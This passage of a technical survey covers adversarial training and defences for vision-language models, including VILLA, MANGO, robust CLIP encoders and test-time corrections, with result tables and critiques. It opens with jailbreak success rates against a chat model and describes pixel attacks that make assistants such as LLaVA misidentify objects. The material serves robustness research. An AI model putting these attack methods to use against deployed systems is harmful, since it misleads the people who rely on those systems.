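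Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting can emphasise only the attacks that training already produces. Their evaluation is similarly limited, covering plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG but not PAP, TAP or PAIR. The released CAT version of Zephyr-7B has an average attack success rate of 5% in that evaluation. When the MixAT researchers tested the same model, those four attacks each succeeded on 2.5% to 5% of requests, while PAP, TAP and PAIR each succeeded on at least 40%.

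## What happens when image and text embeddings are both perturbed?

A model that answers questions about pictures takes an image and a text as input, and training can perturb the embeddings of either. In 2020, researchers extended FreeLB to such models to improve their accuracy on ordinary questions.

### Region features and words in one transformer

The leading models of the time took their image input from a pretrained object detector instead of reading pixels directly. The detector found regions of the image that seemed to contain objects and turned each one into a vector, its region feature. It stayed fixed while the rest of the model trained. Words became embeddings through a learned table, as in BERT. UNITER, the strongest of these models, passed the region features and word embeddings through a single transformer as one sequence, so each word could draw on every region. A small network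 then predicted the answer from the output at a special token that represented the image and text together.

UNITER was pretrained on image-caption pairs, then fine-tuned on individual tasks. In pretraining, it filled in missing words with the help of the image, reconstructed missing image regions and predicted whether a caption matched an image.

### How VILLA works

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, introduced VILLA, which perturbs the region features and the word embeddings separately. Let v be the region features of an image, w the embeddings of the text and y the correct label. VILLA minimises the average of

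L(v, w, y) + R_label + α · R_KL.

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the worst-case label loss for each kind of input:

R_label is the sum of two worst-case losses, one from perturbing only the image embedding v and the other from perturbing only the text embedding w, with the norm of each perturbation at most ε and the label y fixed: R_label = max over ‖δᵥ‖ ≤ ε of L(v + δᵥ, w, y) + max over ‖δ_w‖ ≤ ε of L(v, w + δ_w, y).

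The third term has the same form, but replaces the label loss with the symmetric KL divergence between the predictions with and without the perturbation, which SMART also uses. This term's weight, α, was between 1 and 2. The size of a perturbation is its Euclidean norm over all the region features together or all the word embeddings together.

The KL term can detect changes that the label loss misses. Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.6, "orange" 0.3 and "blue" 0.1, and a perturbation swaps the last two probabilities. If the correct answer is "red", the label loss stays at 0.51, but the symmetric KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.44. Training on both losses therefore pushes the model to keep its whole distribution over answers stable.

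The formula contains four maximisations, but the algorithm searches for only two perturbations, one for the region features and one for the word embeddings. It updates each perturbation to increase the sum of the label loss and the divergence. It does not perturb the position embeddings, which record where each word and region is located. The search otherwise works as in FreeLB: each of three steps contributes a third of the gradient for a single weight update, and the model never trains on the result of the last step.

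VILLA uses this procedure in fine-tuning and in pretraining, where it applies to the missing-word and caption-matching tasks. UNITER-base had originally trained for 200,000 steps, so Gan and colleagues trained their version for 100,000 ordinary steps followed by 100,000 adversarial ones. For UNITER-large, they made only the last 75,000 of 500,000 steps adversarial to save time.

VILLA therefore used more computation for the same number of steps. Gan and colleagues estimate that an adversarial step with three search steps takes three times as much computation as an ordinary one. By that estimate, VILLA took twice the computation of ordinary pretraining for the base model and 30% more for the large one. The ALUM researchers had trained a BERT control model for longer to match the extra computation, but Gan and colleagues did not train such a control.

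### Gains on ordinary tests

The table compares UNITER with and without VILLA. In VQA (visual question answering), the model answers questions about an image. In VCR, it must choose both the right answer and the right reason for it, each from four options. In NLVR2, it judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of images, and in SNLI-VE, whether an image supports a sentence. The image retrieval score is how often the right image ranks first for a caption, and the RefCOCOg score is how often the model finds the region a phrase describes.

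| Task | UNITER-base | VILLA-base | UNITER-large | VILLA-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 72.91 | 73.67 | 74.02 | 74.87 |
| VCR | 58.2 | 60.6 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| NLVR2 | 77.85 | 79.30 | 79.98 | 81.47 |
| SNLI-VE | 78.28 | 79.03 | 79.38 | 80.02 |
| Image retrieval | 72.52 | 74.74 | 75.56 | 76.26 |
| RefCOCOg | 86.52 | 88.03 | 87.73 | 88.97 |

Scores rose on all six tasks for both model sizes and were the best published at the time. The gain on VCR looks largest partly because the model scores only when it chooses both the right answer and the right reason. For the large model, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on answers, 2.0 points on reasons, and 2.9 points on the two combined. A few secondary scores fell slightly. For example, the large model placed a correct caption among its top five for 97.5% of images, down from 98.0%.

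VILLA also helped LXMERT, which processes words and image regions in separate streams before combining them. Gan and colleagues applied VILLA to LXMERT only during fine-tuning, because adversarial pretraining would have taken too long. Accuracy rose from 72.52% to 73.18% on VQA, from 60.28% to 61.12% on GQA (another set of questions about images), and from 74.75% to 75.73% on NLVR2. On VQA and GQA, the model trained with VILLA was less accurate on its training data but more accurate on validation data, which suggests that it overfitted less.

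### Which parts of the method mattered?

Gan and colleagues removed parts of VILLA to see how much each contributed. The VQA and VCR scores below come from different test splits than the scores above.

| Training | VQA, base | VCR, base | VQA, large | VCR, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.70 | 57.31 | 73.82 | 62.15 |
| FreeLB, fine-tuning only | 72.82 | 58.73 | 73.87 | 63.24 |
| VILLA, fine-tuning only | 73.29 | 59.30 | 74.32 | 63.99 |
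| VILLA, pretraining only | 73.03 | 57.82 | 74.05 | 62.99 |
| VILLA, word embeddings only | 73.50 | 59.67 | 74.55 | 64.63 |
| VILLA, region features only | 73.50 | 59.68 | 74.46 | 64.51 |
| Full VILLA | 73.59 | 59.75 | 74.69 | 65.18 |

Adversarial training helped more during fine-tuning than during pretraining. Averaged over six tasks, the base model gained 0.51 points from adversarial pretraining, 0.82 from adversarial fine-tuning and 1.15 from both. For the large model, Gan and colleagues report average gains on VQA and VCR of 1.48 points from pretraining and 2.21 from fine-tuning, but an arithmetic error makes both figures one point too high. The ordinarily trained model's four scores average 73.32, not 72.32, so the gains were 0.48 and 1.21 points, and 1.90 for both stages together.

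More adversarial pretraining helped only a little. A base model pretrained adversarially for all 200,000 steps scored 73.69 on VQA after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with 73.59 for the model pretrained adversarially for half of those steps.

Perturbing only the image embeddings or only the text embeddings gave at least about three quarters of the gain from perturbing both, with little difference between the two. Gan and colleagues had expected perturbing both to add variety and therefore help more. They also tried perturbing both at the same time, with similar results.

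The KL term helped most on VQA, where FreeLB alone barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning. On VCR, FreeLB provided 60% to 70% of the gain from adversarial fine-tuning. The KL term penalises changes in the probabilities of wrong answers as well as the right one. This may help more on VQA, where the model chooses from a large pool of answers, than on VCR, where it has four options.

Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points in the table, such as those between perturbing words and perturbing regions, could be chance, so they mean little. Gan and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs, but two of their tables list different scores for what appears to be the same training. When VILLA is applied only during fine-tuning, the base model scores 59.08 on VCR in one table and 59.30 in the other, and the large model scores 74.48 and 74.32 on VQA.

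The VILLA paper also reports the pretrained models' attention weights, which control how strongly the transformer connects two items in its input. The weights between matching phrases and image regions, or between related regions, averaged 0.223 with VILLA and 0.195 without it, and they were higher with VILLA in all ten categories examined. This fits the idea that VILLA strengthens the connection between words and objects, but a larger attention weight does not prove that the model relies on that connection for its answers.

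### Why these gains do not show resistance to attack

An attacker can change the region features only by changing the image, because the detector computes them from it. A perturbed feature may be one that no image would produce. A small change to the pixels may also move the features far outside the range of perturbations that VILLA trained on.

The settings for VQA suggest that region may be very small. Gan and colleagues list a step size of 0.001 but no radius. If this is the length of each search step, the perturbations used in training lie at most 0.002 from their random start. Suppose one entry of a region feature is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with weights of size 0.001. Changing every pixel by 1/255 in the worst direction would shift that entry by about 0.04, some 20 times the 0.002 limit. The linear argument from 2014 also applies to real detectors, although they are not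 linear. An altered image might also lead the detector to pick out different regions.

In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, two of the four reviewers asked whether VILLA makes models more resistant to attacks on their real inputs. One of them also asked how perturbing embeddings compares with perturbing pixels. The area chair considered the reviewers' concerns resolved, according to the meta-review, but the published paper includes neither a comparison with perturbed pixels nor a test against attacks.

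Gan and colleagues explain that attacks on these models were largely unexplored because it was difficult to carry gradients from the transformer back through the detector to the pixels, and to write misleading text that still fit the image. They note that adversarial training on pixels usually lowers accuracy on clean images, whereas perturbing region features raised it. Without a pixel experiment on UNITER, it is unclear how much of this difference comes from where the perturbation is applied and how much from its size, the model or the task.

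Instead of attacking the models, Gan and colleagues tested them on VQA-Rephrasings, in which people have reworded existing questions. UNITER-base was 70.35% accurate on the original questions and 64.56% on the reworded ones, while VILLA was 71.27% and 65.35% accurate. VILLA did better on both versions but was no less sensitive to the wording, since rewording lowered its accuracy by 5.92 points and UNITER's by 5.79.

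### Tests with changed questions, images and answers

Li, Gan and Liu, three of VILLA's researchers, then ran a broader study, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (2020). They tested UNITER and VILLA on nine sets of questions that differ from ordinary training data. They state that they did not study adversarial robustness. Their tests use fixed questions and images, without searching for changes that defeat a particular model.

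The table shows seven of the nine tests. For the two with edited images, the score is the percentage of answers that became inconsistent after the edit, so lower is better.

| Test | What is different | UNITER-base | VILLA-base | UNITER-large | VILLA-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Rephrasings | Reworded questions | 64.56 | 65.35 | 67.64 | 68.16 |
| VQA-LOL Supplement | Logical combinations of statements | 50.00 | 56.17 | 55.95 | 58.29 |
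| VQA-Introspect | Main question and its sub-question must both be right | 56.80 | 58.29 | 57.64 | 62.00 |
| IV-VQA | An irrelevant object removed | 8.47 | 7.07 | 8.20 | 6.70 |
| CV-VQA | An object removed in a counting question | 40.67 | 38.28 | 36.66 | 37.55 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Different answer frequencies in training and testing | 46.93 | 46.39 | 50.98 | 49.10 |
| GQA-OOD | Emphasis on rare answers | 53.43 | 54.11 | 53.65 | 55.26 |

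VILLA improved the base model on eight of the nine tests and the large model on seven. The base model's largest gain was on VQA-LOL Supplement, a set of yes/no questions on which ordinary UNITER-base scored no better than guessing. Many of these questions are similar in meaning but have different answers. Li and colleagues suggest that small changes to the embeddings act like adding such near-duplicates to the training data. This explanation is hard to reconcile with VILLA's loss, which trains the model to give the same answer when the embeddings change slightly.

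VILLA did worse than ordinary training on VQA-CP v2, by 0.5 points for the base model and 1.9 for the large one. VQA-CP v2 changes how often each answer is correct from training to test, so a model that has learned to guess the most common answer to a type of question does badly. VILLA keeps the original label for every perturbed example, so it does not change the answer frequencies in the training data or discourage the model from relying on them.

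### MANGO: learning to generate the noise

Li and colleagues also proposed MANGO, which replaces VILLA's gradient search with a second, much smaller network called the generator. MANGO feeds Gaussian noise into the generator, scales the output to a Euclidean length of 1 and adds it to the embeddings. The generator learns to raise the label loss and the symmetric KL divergence, while the main model learns to lower them.

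The generator learns one distribution of harmful noise for the whole dataset without receiving the image or the question, whereas VILLA searches for the worst perturbation of each example. Learning a single distribution saves computation because the generator updates only once for every 20 or 40 updates of the main model. A training step took 1.44 seconds, compared with 1.92 for VILLA. The generator is small and easily gets stuck against the large main model, so Li and colleagues regularly replaced it with a new one trained against the current model.

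MANGO also blanks out some image regions and inserts mask tokens into the questions at random. The extra tokens make the training questions longer, which helps because the VQA-LOL test questions are two to three times as long as those in training.

On UNITER-base, MANGO raised the average score from 40.98 to 42.80, compared with 42.37 for VILLA. The average covers the nine tests and ordinary VQA, with the inconsistent answers counted as negative. MANGO reached 42.80 with adversarial training only during fine-tuning. Starting from VILLA's adversarially pretrained model raised its average to 43.08. On ordinary VQA, MANGO scored 73.24, between UNITER's 72.70 and VILLA's 73.59.

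The ablation for UNITER-base separates the learned noise from the masking.

| Perturbation | Rephrasings | LOL Compose | LOL Supplement | IV-VQA (lower is better) | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.56 | 54.54 | 50.00 | 8.47 | 47.29 |
| Gaussian noise on regions | 65.17 | 54.46 | 50.68 | 8.45 | 47.29 |
| Learned noise on regions | 65.42 | 54.59 | 52.54 | 7.52 | 47.38 |
| Learned noise and masking on regions | 65.51 | 56.67 | 55.20 | 7.39 | 47.51 |
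| Gaussian noise on words | 64.73 | 53.66 | 54.59 | 8.46 | 46.59 |
| Learned noise on words | 65.36 | 54.12 | 52.95 | 7.99 | 47.09 |
| Learned noise and masking on words | 65.63 | 55.79 | 56.54 | 7.53 | 47.45 |
| Learned noise and masking on both | 65.80 | 56.22 | 56.49 | 7.32 | 47.52 |

Learned noise beat Gaussian noise in nine of the ten comparisons, though Li and colleagues describe the improvement as universal. The exception was noise on words in LOL Supplement, where Gaussian noise scored 54.59 and learned noise 52.95. On both LOL tests, masking helped more than switching from Gaussian to learned noise. As with VILLA, perturbing one kind of input gave almost all the benefit of perturbing both.

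The comparison with Gaussian noise is also less controlled than the one in the VAT experiments, where both perturbations followed the same procedure. Here the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 in every entry and was added to only half of the training examples. In a word embedding with 768 entries, this noise has a length of about 14, while the learned noise had a length of 1. The Gaussian noise may therefore have done worse because it was too large, rather than because its direction was random.

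The masking doesn't explain all of MANGO's advantage over VILLA. When Li and colleagues added it to VILLA-base, accuracy on VQA-Rephrasings rose only from 65.35% to 65.46%, while MANGO reached 65.91% on the same pretrained model. But they chose the amount of masking separately for each test, and report that the results were sensitive to it.

Li and colleagues report that MANGO set new records on seven of the nine tests, but much of the margin came from UNITER itself. On VQA-Rephrasings, the best MANGO model beat the previous record by 11.74 points, while UNITER-large without MANGO had already beaten it by 11.05.

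### From region features back to pixels

Newer models learn from pixels through a built-in image encoder, without a separate object detector. Gradients can therefore pass from the model's output to the image, which removes one of the two obstacles that kept Gan and colleagues from running an attack.

*A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) describes an attack on models with an image encoder, a text encoder and a module that fuses their outputs. The attacker may change each pixel by a limited amount and replace a limited number of tokens in the caption. The attacker tries to push the fused embedding away from its original value so that the model retrieves the wrong image or text. These limits apply to the image and caption, which an attacker can actually change, whereas VILLA's limit applies to the embeddings. The attack uses the embedding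 only to measure the damage.

Recent defences also perturb pixels and use embeddings for other purposes. Many protect CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to place an image and its caption close together in one embedding space. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes defences that train on adversarial images and use text embeddings as a guide. It also describes a defence that chooses each adversarial image to distort the image embedding as much as possible. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) studies how well robust image encoders protect the assistants built on them.

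*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) comes closest to changing both kinds of embedding, but it does so to defend the model. One version of its method inserts learned vectors, called prompts, into the layers of both the image and text encoders. It trains the prompts on images perturbed with three-step PGD by up to 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel. The tests use a stronger attack, with 100 steps and the same limits.

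These four papers are about attackers, whereas VILLA was meant to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. They don't show whether perturbing both kinds of embedding would still raise that accuracy in models trained from pixels.

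## Can CLIP's image encoder be made robust?

OpenAI trained CLIP's image and text encoders on about 400 million captioned images from the web. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image's embedding and its caption's embedding, and lowers the similarity between the image's embedding and those of the other captions in the same batch.

This lets CLIP sort images into classes without any training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. If sₖ is the cosine similarity between image x and caption k, the probability of class k is

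pₖ(x) = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where τ is a temperature. Small differences in similarity can decide the answer. With τ = 0.01, an image with a similarity of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog" gets a probability of 99.3% for "cat". If an attacker lowers the first similarity by 0.03 and raises the second by the same amount, "dog" wins with 73%.

Very small changes to an image can make CLIP misclassify it. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary CLIP on 14 image datasets in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. A ten-step PGD attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255, one brightness level in a standard image, reduced its average accuracy from 62.03% to 3.06%.

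The weakness also affects other systems. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* that most large vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder because it learned from text. LLaVA, an assistant that answers questions about pictures, passes the encoder's output through a small connecting network to a language model. The language model doesn't receive the pixels, so it can't check the encoder's output against the image. A robust encoder could therefore protect many assistants.

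Unlike VILLA, defences for CLIP perturb the pixels and use the embedding space to measure the harm.

### Three ways to measure the harm

TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE fine-tune the image encoder f on perturbed images and leave the text encoder unchanged. They differ in what they train f to preserve under attack.

TeCoA, from 2022, requires each perturbed image to match the caption of its correct class. It minimises the average of

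max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log p_y(x + δ),

where y is the correct class. This is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, with CLIP's similarity scores in place of an ordinary classifier's outputs. It needs a labelled dataset, usually ImageNet.

PMG-AFT adds two penalties to keep the encoder from forgetting what it learned in pretraining. In the form that Xing and colleagues use, they are

KL( p(x + δ) ‖ p₀(x + δ) ) + KL( p(x + δ) ‖ p(x) ),

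where p₀ is the prediction of the original CLIP. The first keeps the new model close to the old one, and the second keeps its prediction stable under the perturbation, much as VAT does. The original model also receives the perturbed image, so its prediction isn't always a reliable guide.

FARE, from 2024, uses neither labels nor captions. It requires the embedding of the perturbed image to stay close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, and minimises the average of

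max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖₂²,

where f₀ is the original encoder. The fixed target matters. If the encoder only had to match its own clean embedding, it could give every image the same embedding and reach a loss of zero.

FARE's objective is also why its encoder can replace the original one in LLaVA without retraining the language model. The allowed perturbations include δ = 0, so the worst-case distance is at least as large as the distance between the new and original embeddings of the clean image. A low loss therefore keeps both the clean and the perturbed embeddings near the ones LLaVA's language model was trained on. TeCoA doesn't guarantee this because it constrains only the similarities to class captions, so an embedding can change in ways that preserve these similarities but worsen the language model's output.

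The distance an image's embedding moves also limits the damage to classification. If all embeddings have length one and the image's embedding moves by at most 0.03, its similarity to any caption changes by at most 0.03. If the top class has a similarity of 0.30 and the next has 0.22, the top class still leads by at least 0.27 to 0.25.

In practice, the match is imperfect. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary CLIP ranked the right caption first for 86.0% of clean photographs from Flickr30k, a set of captioned images. A FARE encoder trained at a radius of 4/255 did so for 78.3%. An assistant that switches to this encoder presumably also loses some information about ordinary pictures.

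### What does the training cost?

In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared the three methods on 16 datasets. They trained and tested at a radius of 1/255 and attacked with ten-step PGD. The table shows the averages and the results for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-use classes.

| Training | EuroSAT, clean | EuroSAT, robust | 16 datasets, clean | 16 datasets, robust |
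|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.55% | 0.03% | 61.51% | 2.73% |
| TeCoA | 16.36% | 11.95% | 40.23% | 26.54% |
| PMG-AFT | 18.14% | 12.51% | 42.26% | 28.77% |
| FARE | 21.10% | 10.71% | 50.96% | 20.03% |

On average, TeCoA gained about 24 points of robust accuracy and lost 21 points of clean accuracy. FARE gained 17 and lost fewer than 11.

EuroSAT has ten classes, so random guessing gets about 10% right, and a robust accuracy of 11% or 12% is hardly better. An attack can push an accurate but fragile classifier below the level of guessing, and a model that gives every image the same answer will then seem more robust. PCAM, a set of tissue images with only two classes, has the same problem. TeCoA's robust accuracy there rose from 0.09% to 48.34%, although neither TeCoA nor ordinary CLIP does much better than guessing on the clean images. PCAM alone accounts for three points of TeCoA's average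 gain.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. Jiang and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes of small pictures. Xing and colleagues trained a CLIP model of the same size on the full ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million images. On the 14 datasets that both groups tested, TeCoA lost 22.4 points of clean accuracy with Tiny ImageNet and 10.7 with the full ImageNet, while FARE lost 11.3 and 2.6. Robust accuracy was also higher with the full ImageNet, at 33.8% against 25.5% for TeCoA and 21.9% against 20.7% for FARE. Other training settings may also have differed, but much of the loss in the table probably comes from fine-tuning on too little data.

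Larger perturbations are much harder to defend against. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255, the models in the table averaged only 6.48% (TeCoA) and 1.53% (FARE) accuracy. Training at 4/255 raised these figures to 10.15% and 3.78%, but clean accuracy fell further, to 35.57% and 46.23%.

### Fine-tuning on captions from the web

Xing and colleagues suspected that part of the cost comes from teaching CLIP a different task from the one it was pretrained on. TeCoA matches every picture of a dog to the same short caption, whereas CLIP learned from varied captions written for individual pictures. Their method, AdvFLYP, goes back to the original task. It fine-tunes the image encoder on one million captioned images from the web, using CLIP's own contrastive loss. For a batch of N pairs, with sᵢⱼ the similarity between perturbed image i and caption j, this loss is

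−(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ].

The first term is for matching image i to its caption, and the second is for matching caption i to its image. Because the loss for each image depends on the other images in its batch, the inner search optimises all N perturbations together.

The full version adds PMG-AFT's two penalties and a similar pair that compares embeddings instead of predictions. The table gives averages over the 14 datasets, with perturbations of up to 1/255 in both training and attacks. All the methods except AdvFLYP use ImageNet for training.

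| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.03% | 3.06% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 21.92% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.77% | 32.17% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 35.85% | 33.89% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 37.93% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 35.99% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP with all penalties | 55.84% | 39.15% | 37.74% |

The choice of attack affects how robust a defense appears. TGA-ZSR, which trains the encoder to focus on the image areas relevant to the caption, ranked second under PGD but did no better than undefended CLIP under AutoAttack. A gap this large is typical of gradient masking. AdvFLYP's results barely changed between the two attacks.

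AdvFLYP improves on TeCoA in both robust and clean accuracy. Its full version is most fairly compared with PMG-AFT, which also uses penalties, and it scores 3.9 points higher under AutoAttack and 1.6 points higher on clean images. FARE has the best clean accuracy by a wide margin but the lowest robust accuracy of the methods that withstood AutoAttack, so the choice between AdvFLYP and FARE depends on how likely an attack is.

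Adding only the new penalty on predictions to basic AdvFLYP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.94% to 37.40% and slightly lowered clean accuracy. Adding only the new penalty on embeddings raised clean accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50% and left robustness almost unchanged.

Further experiments suggest that the captions matter more than the loss. When Xing and colleagues used the contrastive loss on ImageNet with its class labels as captions, accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.23%, slightly below TeCoA's. This may be partly because a batch can contain two dog pictures with the same caption, and the loss treats each picture as a mismatch for the other's caption. Robustness improved over the earlier methods when another model wrote a separate caption for each ImageNet picture, though less than it did with web data. Both clean and robust accuracy kept rising as the team added more pairs from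 the web.

That trend is encouraging for adversarial training during pretraining, which requires more computation. Double Visual Defense does this at scale, so it doesn't have to repair an encoder that has already learned fragile features. Nie and colleagues object that training from scratch usually requires prohibitive computation, which is why most of this research starts from a pretrained CLIP.

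### Richer captions and the text encoder

Zhang and colleagues traced another weakness to the caption that the attack uses during training. They perturbed pictures of six kinds of animal to make them less similar to "a photo of a" followed by the class name, which worked for every image. But similarity to detailed descriptions of the animals fell for only 64.8% of the images, and rose for some. With a measure that also splits each image into smaller crops, similarity fell for 28.6%, although cropping may itself disrupt a perturbation.

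If a perturbation works only against one particular phrase, training on it may teach the encoder little about the animal. Their method, semantic-aware fine-tuning (SAFT), therefore looks for a perturbation that lowers the average similarity to K descriptions of the class:

δ = the minimiser of (1/K) Σₖ cos( f(x + δ), g(tₖ) ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here g is the text encoder and tₖ is a description. A language model writes the descriptions. Because language models sometimes invent details, a filter discards descriptions that don't fit the class. The image encoder then learns to match the perturbed image to the remaining descriptions.

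Zhang and colleagues report that SAFT's robust accuracy, averaged over 15 datasets not used for fine-tuning, is at least 3.85 points higher than that of earlier methods. They also report the second-highest clean accuracy. These results fit those of AdvFLYP, where more informative captions also helped. But SAFT still needs class labels, and someone has to generate and check descriptions for every class in the fine-tuning data.

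None of these methods protects the text encoder, which matters when an attacker controls the wording, such as the query in an image search. LEAF trains a robust text encoder for such cases. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned both encoders, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 37.74% to 33.89%, with a smaller drop on clean images. But they perturbed only the images, so the text encoder was not trained on altered text. The result supports freezing the text encoder when defending against altered images, but it is weak evidence about altered text.

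### Does robustness sit in the first layers?

Nie and colleagues tested which parts of a fine-tuned encoder make it robust. They replaced the parts of an ordinary CLIP encoder with those of a FARE encoder, one at a time, starting from the input. On Caltech256, a dataset of object photographs, replacing only the first layer raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from zero to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention module raised it to 80.7%, and later replacements added little.

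On Flowers102, a set of flower photographs, replacing the deeper layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Nie and colleagues conclude that the early layers provide most of the robustness, while changes to the deeper layers overfit the encoder to ImageNet.

They found that the first layer had become more sensitive to broad shapes and less sensitive to fine detail, where they expect much of an adversarial perturbation to lie. The first attention module's output barely depended on the image anymore. Its output for a blank white image had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to its outputs for 500 random images, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

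Their method, R-Adapt, imitates both changes without retraining the encoder. It blurs the image slightly, then replaces the output h of the first attention module with

αA + βh,

where A is an array of numbers that stays the same for every image. In the version that takes A from a FARE encoder, α is 1.2 and β is zero, so the module's output no longer depends on the picture at all. Information about the picture still gets through, because a transformer also carries each module's input around it to the next layer. A stronger version, R-Adapt⁺, learns A from 2,000 perturbed ImageNet images and uses α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

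The table shows average accuracy on 16 datasets. Nie and colleagues trained all the defences at a radius of 4/255.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.7% | 48.6% | 48.4% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 54.5% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Adapt⁺ | 67.0% | 61.3% | 57.9% | 53.5% |

R-Adapt⁺ loses only 2.8 points of clean accuracy on average, against 13.6 for FARE. It loses more on some datasets, such as a fall from 90.8% to 81.5% on Food101, a set of food photographs, but its smaller average loss doesn't depend on any attack.

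The robust accuracies are harder to believe. TeCoA loses barely one point from the clean images to an attack at 4/255, and quadrupling the radius makes almost no difference. Under another attack, C&W, FARE's accuracy was 54.6% at a radius of 1/255 and 54.5% at 4/255. An attack that doesn't improve with a larger radius is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. When Jiang and colleagues tested a TeCoA model trained at 4/255, its accuracy fell from 35.57% to 10.15% at the same radius. That model had much less training data, but data alone is unlikely to explain such a difference.

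The AutoAttack figures don't establish whether these defenses are robust. The 57.2% accuracy that Nie and colleagues report for R-Adapt⁺ comes from the cross-entropy part of AutoAttack alone, and ordinary PGD lowered accuracy further, to 53.5%. They ran the other parts separately, and FAB, one of these, left even undefended CLIP with 27.7% accuracy at both 2/255 and 4/255. TGA-ZSR kept 50.2% under the cross-entropy part at 4/255, but a version trained by Xing and colleagues had almost zero accuracy under the full AutoAttack at 1/255.

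The blur also had a surprising effect, raising robust accuracy on Caltech256 from zero to 57.5% by itself. An attacker who knows about the blur can compute gradients through it and look for smooth perturbations that survive it. Nie and colleagues don't state whether their attacks did this. Their account of the early layers may still be correct, but it relies on the same kind of attack as the results for R-Adapt. Testing the account properly would require a full AutoAttack that computes gradients through the blur.

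### Do the assistants benefit?

Nie and colleagues also put R-Adapt⁺ into LLaVA. They perturbed 300 photographs by up to 16/255 per pixel, using a 300-step attack meant to make LLaVA misidentify an object. A caption or answer counted as correct if it identified the original object.

| LLaVA encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
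| Ordinary | 100% | 21.3% | 100% | 22.6% |
| R-Adapt⁺, trained at 4/255 | 100% | 38.7% | 100% | 36.3% |
| R-Adapt⁺, trained at 8/255 | 100% | 64.3% | 98.7% | 61.9% |
| R-Adapt⁺, trained at 16/255 | 99.3% | 85.3% | 98.3% | 79.4% |

Protecting the encoder clearly helped the assistant against this attack, most of all when the training radius equalled the attacker's. The defence also worked on Qwen3-VL, an assistant with a different kind of image encoder. Training at a radius of 4/255 raised its caption accuracy under attack from 28.7% to 76.7%, and a larger radius brought no further gain.

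The small loss on clean images may understate how much detail the encoder loses. The ordinary LLaVA identified every object correctly before the attack, so the test was too easy to reveal a moderate loss. Reading a sign or counting people requires more detail than naming an object. The experiment also compares R-Adapt⁺ only with no defence, so it doesn't establish whether R-Adapt⁺ protects LLaVA better than a FARE encoder would.

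### Correcting the image at test time

Test-time defences leave the encoder unchanged and alter each incoming image instead. The test-time counterattack (TTC), from 2025, assumes that an adversarial perturbation has moved the image's embedding to a wrong place and tries to push it out again. It adds a second perturbation, chosen as

δ = the maximiser of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where x is the image as received, which an attacker may already have perturbed. This search needs no label. As in VAT, the gradient gives no direction at δ = 0, so the search starts from random noise.

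The objective rewards any large movement, even if it doesn't lead back to the right class. Jiang and colleagues argue that TTC's search is therefore too narrow. At each step, their version, DOC, adds a small random component at right angles to the gradient, and it averages the direction over successive steps. It also measures how far an image's embedding turns under random noise to estimate how much correction the image needs.

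Their explanation of that estimate contradicts their formula. They describe a large turn in an image's embedding under noise as a sign of an attack, but the formula corrects such images less. Their tests of the threshold fit the formula, which suggests that the images needing correction are those whose embeddings turn unusually little under noise.

At a perturbation size of 4/255, TTC averaged 21.22% accuracy under PGD and 55.63% on clean images, while DOC averaged 31.02% and 58.26%. Ordinary CLIP had 61.51% accuracy on clean images and almost 0% under attack. DOC's advantage over TTC shrank from about ten points under PGD to about four under AutoAttack, so part of that advantage depends on which attack is used.

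The average again hides a drop on ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell from 59.72% to 32.36% with TTC and to 41.91% with DOC because both sometimes "corrected" images that nobody had attacked. On EuroSAT, DOC raised clean accuracy by about ten points. But in a separate comparison, adding random noise to the images raised accuracy there by as much, so little of the gain can be attributed to the search for a counterattack.

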